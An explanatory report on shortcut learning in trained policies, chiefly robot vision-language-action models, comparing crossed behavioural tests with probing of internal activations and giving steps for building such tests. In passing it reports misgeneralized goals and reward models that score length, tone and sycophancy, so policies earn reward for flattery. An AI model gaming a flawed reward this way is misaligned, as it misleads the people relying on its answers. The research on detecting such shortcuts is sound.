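# Testing policies where their shortcuts fail, compared with decoding their internal representations

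## What is a shortcut in a policy, and what are the two ways of looking for one?

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a robot arm, the observation may be a camera image and a typed instruction, and the action may be a short series of joint movements. Engineers usually train a policy rather than write it by hand. They collect demonstrations of the right behaviour or define a reward, then adjust a neural network until its actions match the demonstrations or earn the reward. The trained network scores well, but it doesn't come with a readable description of what its actions depend on.

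Training data nearly always contain more regularities than the one the engineers had in mind. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can label cows well by detecting grass, but it then mislabels a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcuts" for such decision rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Policies learn shortcuts too. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy on two tasks, each with its own camera position. When they gave the robot the second task's instruction but kept the camera in the first task's position, it carried out the first task.

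Researchers look for shortcuts in two ways. One is to put the policy in situations where the accidental regularity no longer holds and record what it does. The other is to record the activity inside the network and train a second, much smaller model to extract information from that activity. The two methods yield different kinds of evidence and can support different conclusions about the same policy.

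### The running example

A small task from *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) is enough to set out the definitions. The paper studies vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the task, built in the robot simulator RoboTwin 2.0, a cube lies in the centre of a table, and the instruction tells the robot to place it on a mat to the left or on a mat to the right. Gerigk and colleagues generated 200 training episodes of each kind. Every "left" episode had a brown background and every "right" episode had a white one.

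The instruction here is the intended feature, T, meaning the property that ought to determine the action. The background is the cue, Z, a property that accompanied T in training but does not make an action right. Two instructions and two backgrounds give four combinations, of which training covered two:

| | Brown background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction "left"** | 200 training episodes. T and Z both call for left. | Never in training. T calls for left, Z for right. |
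| **Instruction "right"** | Never in training. T calls for right, Z for left. | 200 training episodes. T and Z both call for right. |

The statistical link between T and Z in the training data is a spurious correlation, meaning that it need not hold elsewhere. Gerigk and colleagues write the condition as I(T;Z) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In this task the link is as strong as it can be, because "left" and "right" occur equally often, so the instruction carries one bit, and knowing the background provides that whole bit. Xing and colleagues state the same condition in terms of probabilities. If instruction and background were independent, "left" with brown would make up ½ × ½ = ¼ of the training episodes, but it makes up ½.

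A shortcut, in a policy, is a learned dependence of the actions on the cue in place of the intended feature. Gerigk and colleagues write the intended policy as π(A | U, T) and the shortcut policy as π(A | U, Z). A is the action, and U is the visual information that any competent policy needs, such as where the cube lies. U appears in both expressions, and this has a practical consequence. A shortcut policy need not be clumsy. It can find the cube, grasp it and set it down neatly on a mat, and only the choice of mat depends on the wrong thing. (When a policy keeps its skill in new conditions but competently pursues the wrong goal, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the failure goal misgeneralization.)

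The people who want the robot to obey instructions decide that the instruction is the intended feature and the background is the cue; nothing in the 400 episodes marks them that way. If those people had wanted a robot that sorts cubes by the colour of the wall behind the table, they could have used the same data, and a policy that followed the instruction would be the one with the shortcut.

### Why a held-out test gives both rules the same score

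The training distribution describes which situations occur in the training episodes and how often. The test distribution describes the same for the episodes used in evaluation. The two are usually identical, because engineers set aside a random part of the data, train the network on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This catches a network that has only memorised its training episodes.

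We can't tell from the held-out episodes whether a policy follows the instruction or the background, because every episode comes from one of the two cells that training covered. In both cells, an idealised policy that always follows the instruction chooses the same mat as one that always follows the background, so both score 100%. Adding more episodes from these cells would not distinguish them. Real robots also drop cubes, so the actual score might be 90%, but it would be the same under either rule.

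A rule that picks a mat for each of the four cells makes four choices. The training data fixes two of them and leaves two free, so four different rules fit the data perfectly: follow the instruction, follow the background, go left whenever the two disagree, or go right whenever they disagree. All four score 100% on the held-out episodes.

The ordinary test would still fail to reveal the shortcut if the pairing were slightly imperfect. Suppose one episode in twenty had the "wrong" background. About one in twenty held-out episodes would have it too, so the policy that relies on the background would score about 95%. Few people would find that score suspicious for a robot that sometimes fumbles.

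In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures could not show which of the three it used. On pictures with the positions changed, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

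This situation is an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline selects predictors only by held-out performance, its choice among them is arbitrary. The predictor the engineers want may well be in the set, but nothing would make the pipeline return it.

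D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a different problem, in which relying on the cue improves predictions on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The surgeons' judgment could draw on information that was not in the photograph, so the best possible predictor on those data had to use the ink. In the robot task, the instruction alone is enough for a perfect score, and the background adds nothing. The task's data instead lack what statisticians call positivity, which requires every combination of T and Z to have some chance of occurring, because two of the combinations never occur.

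The choice can be arbitrary, depending only on the random seed used in training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The seed set each network's initial weights and the particular mazes it trained on. They then replaced the yellow line with two objects, a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents still navigated competently, but many preferred the green line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is mainly because the agents relied on different colour channels. A screen makes yellow out of red and green, so an agent could learn to find the line through either channel, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. The mazes are toys with unnaturally pure colours, and the channel explanation accounts for only part of the variation between agents.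 The experiment is still direct evidence of underspecification, because the same procedure produced all the agents.

So a high score on held-out data doesn't show which rule a policy has learned. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when a robot's scene always comes with the same task, success doesn't show whether the policy followed the instruction or inferred the task from the scene. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires something other than the ordinary test.

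### Running the policy, or reading its activations

The more obvious remedy is to run the policy in the two empty cells of the table, giving the instruction "left" with a white background and "right" with a brown one, and to record which mat the cube ends up on. The two idealised policies, which agreed on every held-out episode, now disagree on every episode. This report uses the term broken-shortcut test for any test on inputs where the cue no longer predicts the intended feature. If the cue and the intended feature also indicate different actions, as they do in the two empty cells, it is a crossed test. A grey background would break the shortcut without crossing it, since grey never appeared with either mat. The idea is older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a story about laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even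 though rats have poor colour vision. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared, because the rats had been following the odour of the paint. The experimenters discovered this without examining the inside of a rat, and a crossed test likewise needs no access to the inside of the network. It does require somebody to have thought of the cue and to have a way of staging the missing combinations.

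The second method, probing, doesn't require the robot to act. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a pattern of numbers, called activations, that is the network's representation of the input at that layer. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict some property from the activations alone. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the original network f maps an input x to an output, f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to the property of interest. For the robot, researchers would feed the network images and instructions from all four cells, record the activations, and train one probe to recover the instruction and another to recover the background. Probing requires access to the network's internals, which outsiders often lack, but it gives a separate result for each layer and can detect a property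 even when the robot's actions don't reveal it.

### Decodable and used

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. The network uses a property when changing that property inside the network, while holding the rest fixed, changes what the network does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical paper on how to read beliefs and other attitudes off AI systems, draws the same distinction between information, which is activity that correlates with upstream states of the world, and use, which is activity that plays a role downstream.

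A probe can find information that the policy doesn't use, because the probe's accuracy depends on the activations and the labels that researchers supply, not on the robot's action. Belinkov criticizes early probing work for ignoring the original network's task once the representations have been extracted, which leaves open whether the network uses what the probe found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, add that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

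The two idealised robots both take in the whole camera image and the whole instruction. The background fills a good part of the image, so a probe on the early layers could probably recover it from either robot, including the one whose choice of mat never depends on it. A probe could probably recover the instruction from both as well. The probes could then give identical results for the two robots, even though they do opposite things in every crossed episode.

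A policy may use a property for one aspect of its behaviour and not another. If an instruction changes the speed of a robot's arm but never its choice of mat, the instruction is "used" by the definition, even though the robot does not follow it. Anyone who claims that a policy uses a property therefore has to specify which behaviour the property affects.

Barez and colleagues describe limits to both probing and behavioural testing. They consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from probe results that a model relies on a property, or to judge from them whether the model is safe. They also say that two models with identical behaviour may compute it very differently, one robustly and one in a brittle way, so good behaviour on a finite set of tests does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Someone who wants to know whether the robot will go to the left mat when told to, in a room with white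 walls, has to decide what they can conclude from each kind of result.

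## Why do trained policies come to rely on shortcuts?

Gerigk and colleagues deliberately built the spurious correlation into their cube task, but the usual ways of collecting and training on real data produce such correlations unintentionally.

### Data collected in separate parts

Robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to record, so the largest datasets pool the work of many laboratories. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open one, holds more than a million episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its parts and found that most cover fewer than ten tasks, with little change of scene or camera position. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks they counted overlapped between parts. A policy that can recognise the laboratory from the look of the room can therefore rule out most of the tasks.

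To see how strong a correlation this creates, consider a dataset with two parts of equal size. Let u be the intended features, such as the instruction, and v the cues, such as the viewpoint. Xing and colleagues assume that u and v are independent within each part and that no value of either occurs in both parts. They measure the link between u and v across the whole dataset by normalized mutual information, 2I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v)), where I is mutual information and H is entropy, a variable's uncertainty in bits. This measure is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other.

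The viewpoint reveals only one thing about the instruction, namely which part the episode comes from. With two equal parts that is one bit, so I(u;v) = 1. The entropy of u is the average of its entropies in the two parts, plus one bit for the choice of part, and the same holds for v. Substituting these gives

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the four within-part entropies (u and v in each of the two parts). The cube task has one instruction and one background per part, so C = 0 and the result is 1. If each of the four entropies is 1 bit, as with two equally likely values, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. At 4 bits each, or sixteen equally likely values, C is 16 and the result is 0.2.

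The mutual information is one bit in all three cases, but that bit is a smaller share of the information needed to identify the task when each part has more instructions. With one instruction per part, the viewpoint alone identifies the task, whereas with sixteen it only narrows thirty-two tasks to sixteen, and the policy has to get the remaining four bits from the instruction. Variety in viewpoints lowers the result of the formula just as much, but it works by making the cue harder to recognise.

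Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on normalized mutual information for parts that overlap, 1 − C / (C + 4 − K). K measures how much of each part's data falls on shared values, and runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, where the bound is zero. Their proof holds only if the shared values are equally common in both parts, a condition they don't state. Otherwise, a few shared episodes are not enough to break a spurious correlation. Suppose both parts contain both instructions and both backgrounds, but "left" and brown each occur in 95% of the first part's episodes and 5% of the second's. The overlap is complete, so the bound is zero, yet the usual pairing still holds in about 90% of all episodes and the normalized mutual information is about 0.55.

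Xing and colleagues ran controlled experiments in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm puts a bowl on a red plate. Each task starts the bowl in a different place, which the instruction names. Each training set had 200 demonstrations per task and was split into two parts, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera angles. The test showed each part's bowl positions from the other part's camera angles. Across training sets, the researchers varied the width of the camera ranges, the distance between those ranges, the number of bowl positions per part (from one to five) and the distance between the two parts' bowl positions.

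More variety within the parts of the training data and less distance between them reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies that Xing and colleagues trained, including π0, a model with extensive pretraining on robot data. Each policy went from never succeeding under the swapped pairing to sometimes succeeding, and it stopped using the shortcut before it mastered the task. Extra bowl positions, though, did not help Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. Variety could also do harm. Raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, while giving each task its own viewpoint, reduced the success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to zero. Xing and colleagues chose the camera ranges to find the point where behaviour flips, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

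They also changed the training data of a real robot that had learned to pick its task by camera position. With the cameras swapped, it had succeeded in 20% of trials. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75%. Human raters gave the original policy a shortcut score of 0.6 out of 1 and the new policy a score of 0. Each of the two original tasks was still filmed from only one position, so the robot had never seen the combinations it was tested on. The change is large, though there were only about ten trials per condition.

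Policies trained on Open X-Embodiment itself also have this problem. Xing and colleagues told three of them to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator, a task from the part of the dataset called Bridge. All three consistently tried to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in another part, RT-1. This shows that they neglected the instruction, but not which visual property they followed.

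### Why the cue wins when both features fit

When the cue and the intended feature both fit the training data, which one the policy learns depends partly on how easy each is to learn.

A network can learn to use only one of two equally predictive features. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each image joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this reliance on the digit.

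A network can rely on a feature that is easy to extract over one that is more reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a second feature whose size in the input they could vary. When both were 90% reliable, networks relied more on the larger one. When the second feature was 64 times as large, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even though it was right only 85% of the time. Networks showed the same bias towards the larger feature in images where a coloured circle and a coloured square both indicated the label and one covered more pixels. A robot policy may likewise come to rely on the background,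 which can fill much of the image.

Xing and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear policy, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs and whose weights all start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the correct action. Suppose the instruction takes the values −1 and 1, the background takes the values −5 and 5, and the two always have the same sign in training. The background's weight grows five times as fast, and because its values are also five times as large, it contributes twenty-five times as much to the output. Later steps preserve that ratio, so the policy follows the background in every crossed episode.

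Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased. The two features sometimes conflicted in their data, and those examples probably allowed training to correct the weights. Networks with nonlinear layers were still biased, and deeper networks were more biased. A feature's size in the input also seems to matter early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance. In its dataset of coloured digits, colour alone accounts for about a quarter of the variance.

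Text also has stronger and weaker features. Researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to tell Spanish code from English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text, and found that they could assign each feature a single number for its strength, like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which feature the model would follow in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn some other feature that happened to accompany lies.

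A feature's strength depends on the learner as well as the text. The features ranked noticeably differently for probes trained on the same data, mostly according to how far each one shifted the average activations. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely on it more but barely affected the probe. In a few pairs, the stronger feature changed when the correlation was reversed. These results come from classifiers, so the ranking may not carry over to policies that act over many steps.

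More data does not always stop a learner from relying on a shortcut. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a learner as choosing the rule with the smallest L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because of the rule's errors. If the background rule takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the instruction rule but needs 0.1 more bits per example, the learner switches to the instruction rule after 10,000 examples. In the cube task, D is zero for both rules, so the learner never switches, however many episodes the engineers add.

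According to this theory, more data can also do harm. If a complicated cue predicts the training labels better than the intended feature, a learner with enough examples will eventually switch to the cue. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with misleading colours and small watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

### When the cue is a consequence of the action

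In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the method's characteristic failure with two networks that learn to drive. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the first learns to brake only when the light is on. When the first network controls the car, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it never brakes.

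The extra input made the policy worse because it contained an effect of the action the network had to predict. In the recordings, the expert sees the pedestrian and brakes, which turns on the light. When the policy drives, its own actions turn on the light, so the light is no longer connected to the pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in several standard control tasks and video games. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they had the lower error on held-out demonstrations and the lower score in the game. A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which the paper cites, had the same pattern. A network that also received the car's past positions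 predicted held-out actions better, but it covered a distance of 145 against 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the number of collisions varied a lot. In both cases the held-out test favoured the worse policy.

Later work narrowed the problem down to one common cue, the policy's own previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every time step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A policy that repeats the last action is right at every step but one, yet it would never leave the junction. They expect this "copycat problem" when expert actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can work out past actions from its observations. The second condition is easy to meet, since imitators commonly recover past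 actions from a series of observations even when they aren't given them (*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, 2021).

Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six simulated robots they tried. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of the error for the expert. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the previous movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

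Not all imitation methods carry this risk. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with diffusion policies, a newer kind that generates actions by gradually removing noise. Older regression policies copied their past actions too much, but the diffusion policies depended on their past actions far less than the experts did.

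Modern policies still have problems when they use histories, and *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how few of the possible histories appear in training. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations can include only a tiny share of them. A policy that makes a small mistake soon has a history unlike any in training. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot has to type a seven-digit code, which requires keeping track of how many buttons it has pressed. Training the visual encoder to predict that number directly improved its predictions on unseen expert demonstrations. But on the robot's own attempts, prediction accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The encoder had learned to predict the number from cues that were reliable only in expert histories.

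Predicting longer stretches of future actions at once made the policies more robust, but didn't close the gap. Replacing the full history with a few key moments, such as each press of a button, worked better. This makes an imperfect attempt look more like a demonstration.

### Post-training of language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its observation and the response as its action. After pretraining, developers usually train it further on examples of good responses or on human preferences, and both kinds of data contain accidental patterns.

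*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods of training Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contain a planted spurious pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is another preference-based method. The table gives average accuracy (%) on broader test data for six of the nine patterns.

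| Planted pattern | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths: correct solutions contain an irrelevant word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: the answer comes late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
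| Documents: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: responses use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

More contamination often had little effect, and SFT even improved on maths. The largest drop came where the pattern itself was a wrong answer to most test questions, because a model trained to reproduce "no answer" will give that answer. DPO's scores never changed by more than about three points. Shuieh and colleagues take the maths results as a sign that preference methods can be robust, but DPO may simply have changed the models less, since it made one pass through the data, compared with three for SFT, and used about a seventh of the learning rate.

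Accuracy is also a weak measure here of whether a model relies on a cue as a shortcut. A model that puts a date in every answer can still answer correctly, so steady accuracy doesn't show that it ignored the cue.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, shortcuts can also form in the reward model. Developers first train this model on pairs of responses, then train the policy to produce responses that it scores highly. The usual reward model sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Any feature that is more common in preferred responses can help the model fit the data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) found that a standard reward model's scores correlated strongly with the length of a response, and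 to a lesser degree with its tone and with sycophancy. A policy trained on such scores earns reward for being long or flattering, so the error is in the reward, not in how the policy learned from it. DPO has no separate reward model, but its training objective contains an implicit one that can pick up the same cues.

Reward functions that robots learn from preferences can also depend on the wrong features. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which this happened even with large numbers of comparisons.

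RM-Bench, a benchmark with subtle differences of content and style, indicates how far reward models rely on such cues. Ye and colleagues list the scores of twelve existing reward models. All chose the better response in at least 80% of the easy comparisons, but nine did so in fewer than half of the hard ones, and the lowest score was 34.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the weakest models must have been following something that pointed to the worse response.

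Ye and colleagues then trained a reward model with penalties for relying on length, tone and similar cues. The correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero, and policies trained with it won more comparisons against GPT-4 than policies trained with the standard one. But the penalized reward model still chose the better response in only 46.9% of the hard comparisons.

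## How is a test built and scored in which the shortcut fails?

The possible causes described so far are the camera position, the look of the room, the policy's own last action, and the length of a response. A broken-shortcut test can help show whether a given policy relies on one of them. The procedure below has six steps. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that a failure has only one plausible explanation.

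### Steps 1 and 2: name the cue and check the training data

The researcher first writes down the intended feature, the suspected cue, and the action that each value of either one implies. For the left/right robot, the suspected cue is the background, where brown means left and white means right. A suspicion such as "it relies on the scene" is too vague for the researcher to predict what the policy would do.

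The second step is to check that the cue predicts the intended feature in training. If it doesn't, training gave no incentive to learn it, and any failure needs another explanation. Sometimes counting training examples is enough. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models that read two sentences and judge whether the first entails the second. They suspected that the models answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In the training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation and keep the first one.

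A cue like "the look of the scene" is too diffuse to count, so a test can instead remove the intended feature and measure how well policies do with what remains. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three vision-language-action models on LIBERO without any instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of episodes and π0.5 in 51.7%, compared with about 97% for each with the instruction. In the part of LIBERO where all tasks share one scene, both fell to about 10%, as we would expect if they had been identifying the task from the scene elsewhere. The third model, π0, succeeded in only 18.5% of episodes overall, which is harder to interpret because the empty instruction itself may have disrupted its behavior.

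Both checks concern what a policy could have learned. They don't show what it does when the cue and the instruction disagree.

### Step 3: choose an operation

There are four ways to break the link between the cue and the intended feature. The table compares two idealised robots that never drop a cube, one that follows the instruction and one that follows the background.

| Operation | What changes for the left/right robot | Robot that follows the instruction | Robot that follows the background |
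|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | The background is plain grey | Correct, unless the grey disturbs it | Unpredictable |
| Randomize the cue | A coin toss picks brown or white | 100% correct | 50% correct |
| Cross the cue | "Left" with white, "right" with brown | 100% correct | 0% correct, always the other mat |
| Change the cue alone | Each episode runs twice, once with each background | Same mat both times | A different mat each time |

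Removal is the weakest of the four because the camera still records something where the background was, such as a grey wall or a black rectangle, which may never have appeared in training. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example in which masking a small part of an image made convolutional networks output the wrong class, whichever part was covered. The networks seemed to be responding to the mask itself. Researchers can instead fill the gap with noise, an average over plausible replacements or generated scenery, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that these methods can also add artifacts. So if the robot fails in front of a grey wall, it may have needed the brown or white one, or the grey may have disturbed it.

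Removing a cue can also hide a shortcut that depends on it. A policy might follow the background when it is familiar and the instruction otherwise, so in front of a plain grey wall it would appear to have no shortcut. Fang and colleagues tested a similar case. They asked policies for an object other than the one used in the scene's training task, sometimes leaving the original object on the table and sometimes removing it. π0 touched the requested object in 92.7% of episodes when the original object was absent, but in 70.9% when it was present. For π0.5, the figures were 68.5% and 39.3%. Testing only with the original object absent would have missed much of its influence.

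Randomizing means drawing the cue independently of the intended feature. With two backgrounds, half of the episodes keep the training pairing, so the success rate is the average of the matched and crossed rates. The robot that follows the background scores 50%, which someone who saw only that number might mistake for clumsiness. But the researcher needn't know which action each value of the cue calls for. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, applied randomization to CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts chains of five tasks at a table. In training, the blocks on the table can start anywhere within a range, but the released test always puts them in the same poses. When the researchers drew new poses from the training range, the average number of tasks completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14 for the policy X-VLA, and by 0.75 and 0.50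 for two others. The new poses were no less familiar from training than the fixed ones, so the drop is evidence that the policies overfit to the fixed poses, though it doesn't show what they did instead.

Crossing is the strongest operation because the two explanations predict different actions in every episode, and the policy performed both actions in training. The policy has also seen both backgrounds and both instructions, so only their combination is new. Clumsiness could make the robot drop cubes, but clumsiness alone would not make it place them neatly on the mat that matches the background.

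One crossing may not separate every shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction. Five of six vision-language-action models reached almost exclusively for the place where the requested object had stood in training. Two shortcuts could explain this. A model could respond to the scene by doing its usual task, or respond to the object's name by going to where that object used to be. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which they left the scene unchanged but requested a different object in it, one that had stood elsewhere in its own training task. The location of the scene's usual task, the requested object's old place and its current place were then all different. Three models went to the location of the scene's usual task, and the other three went mostly to the requested object's old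 place.

Both features also have to be clearly present. The best-known crossed test in computer vision combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and records which of the two a network names. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that one of the two is often nearly unrecognisable, as when an elephant's skin covers the shape of a keyboard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement on what they saw was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture in these images also carries colour and parts of the original outline. A network's apparent preference may therefore reflect only which feature was easier to see. The left/right robot is a simpler case because its typed instruction is equally legible whatever the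 wall behind the table looks like.

The fourth operation, changing the cue alone, produces matched pairs. The researcher runs the same episode twice, with the same cube position, the same instruction and the same random numbers if the policy uses any. Only the background differs, so if the policy chooses a different mat, the background caused the change. Pairs can also detect a cue that shifts behaviour without fully determining it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give language-model agents each question with and without an irrelevant tag.

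Pairs can also measure the effect of the intended feature. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang and colleagues keep the starting state of the robot and the scene fixed and change only the instruction, by replacing a noun or substituting a random sentence. A thorough test needs both kinds of pair, because a robot that always goes left is unaffected by the background but still ignores instructions.

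*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes such pairs in language research. Experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer while keeping any accidental patterns. For a photograph of two dogs, an expert changes "two" to "three" in the caption, which makes a true sentence false. A model that relies on some other feature of the sentence will give the same answer as before. The team built these contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. The researchers advise writing the edits without consulting a model, since otherwise the test will be fitted to that model's weaknesses.

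In a robot test, the two episodes of a pair start out identical, but once the robot's movements differ, the camera images differ too, and later differences may only be consequences of the first. Comparing which mat the robot chose is therefore safer than comparing every movement. Simulated episodes are also not exactly repeatable, as Jiang, Tan and colleagues note, so a good test includes some pairs in which nothing is changed, to measure how often the robot's choice of mat differs anyway.

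### Steps 4 and 5: keep the task equally hard, and check that it can be done

A policy may fail on crossed inputs because they are harder rather than because it relies on a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen guarded against this when they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The suspected shortcuts give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", although both sentences use the same words. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't reject the second sentence just because it was odd. Where an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant construction in the training set.

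With robots, the main danger is that the new combination requires a new skill. The left/right robot has placed cubes on both mats, so it has the skill for all four cells. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, sometimes asks for an object that was only part of the background in training. A policy may identify such an object but be unable to grasp it, so they record contact with the object separately from task completion. In the suite where π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes, it finished the task in only 34.4%. When Xing and colleagues compared policies trained on different data, they kept the test viewpoints the same within each set of comparisons so that no policy would face easier camera angles than another.

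Step 5 is to confirm that a policy following the intended feature could succeed, for example by asking people to do the task. On a sample of HANS, paid online workers were right 76% of the time and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so they probably weren't using the suspected rules. The four models were almost always right on the half where the rules work, but mostly scored below 10% on the other half, where guessing would give 50%.

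Another way to check that a test can be passed is to train a model on data without the spurious correlation. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 new examples of the HANS type to a training set of about 393,000. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, except for one with no access to word order, which still failed where word order matters. So the other models could pass, but the original training data had not led them to the right rule. They may have partly memorised the templates, since they didn't always transfer what they had learned to types of sentence left out of the new data. The equivalent for the left/right robot is to train a second robot on all four cells, with the same total number of demonstrations. If the second robot also fails with "left" and a white wall, the test is too hard.

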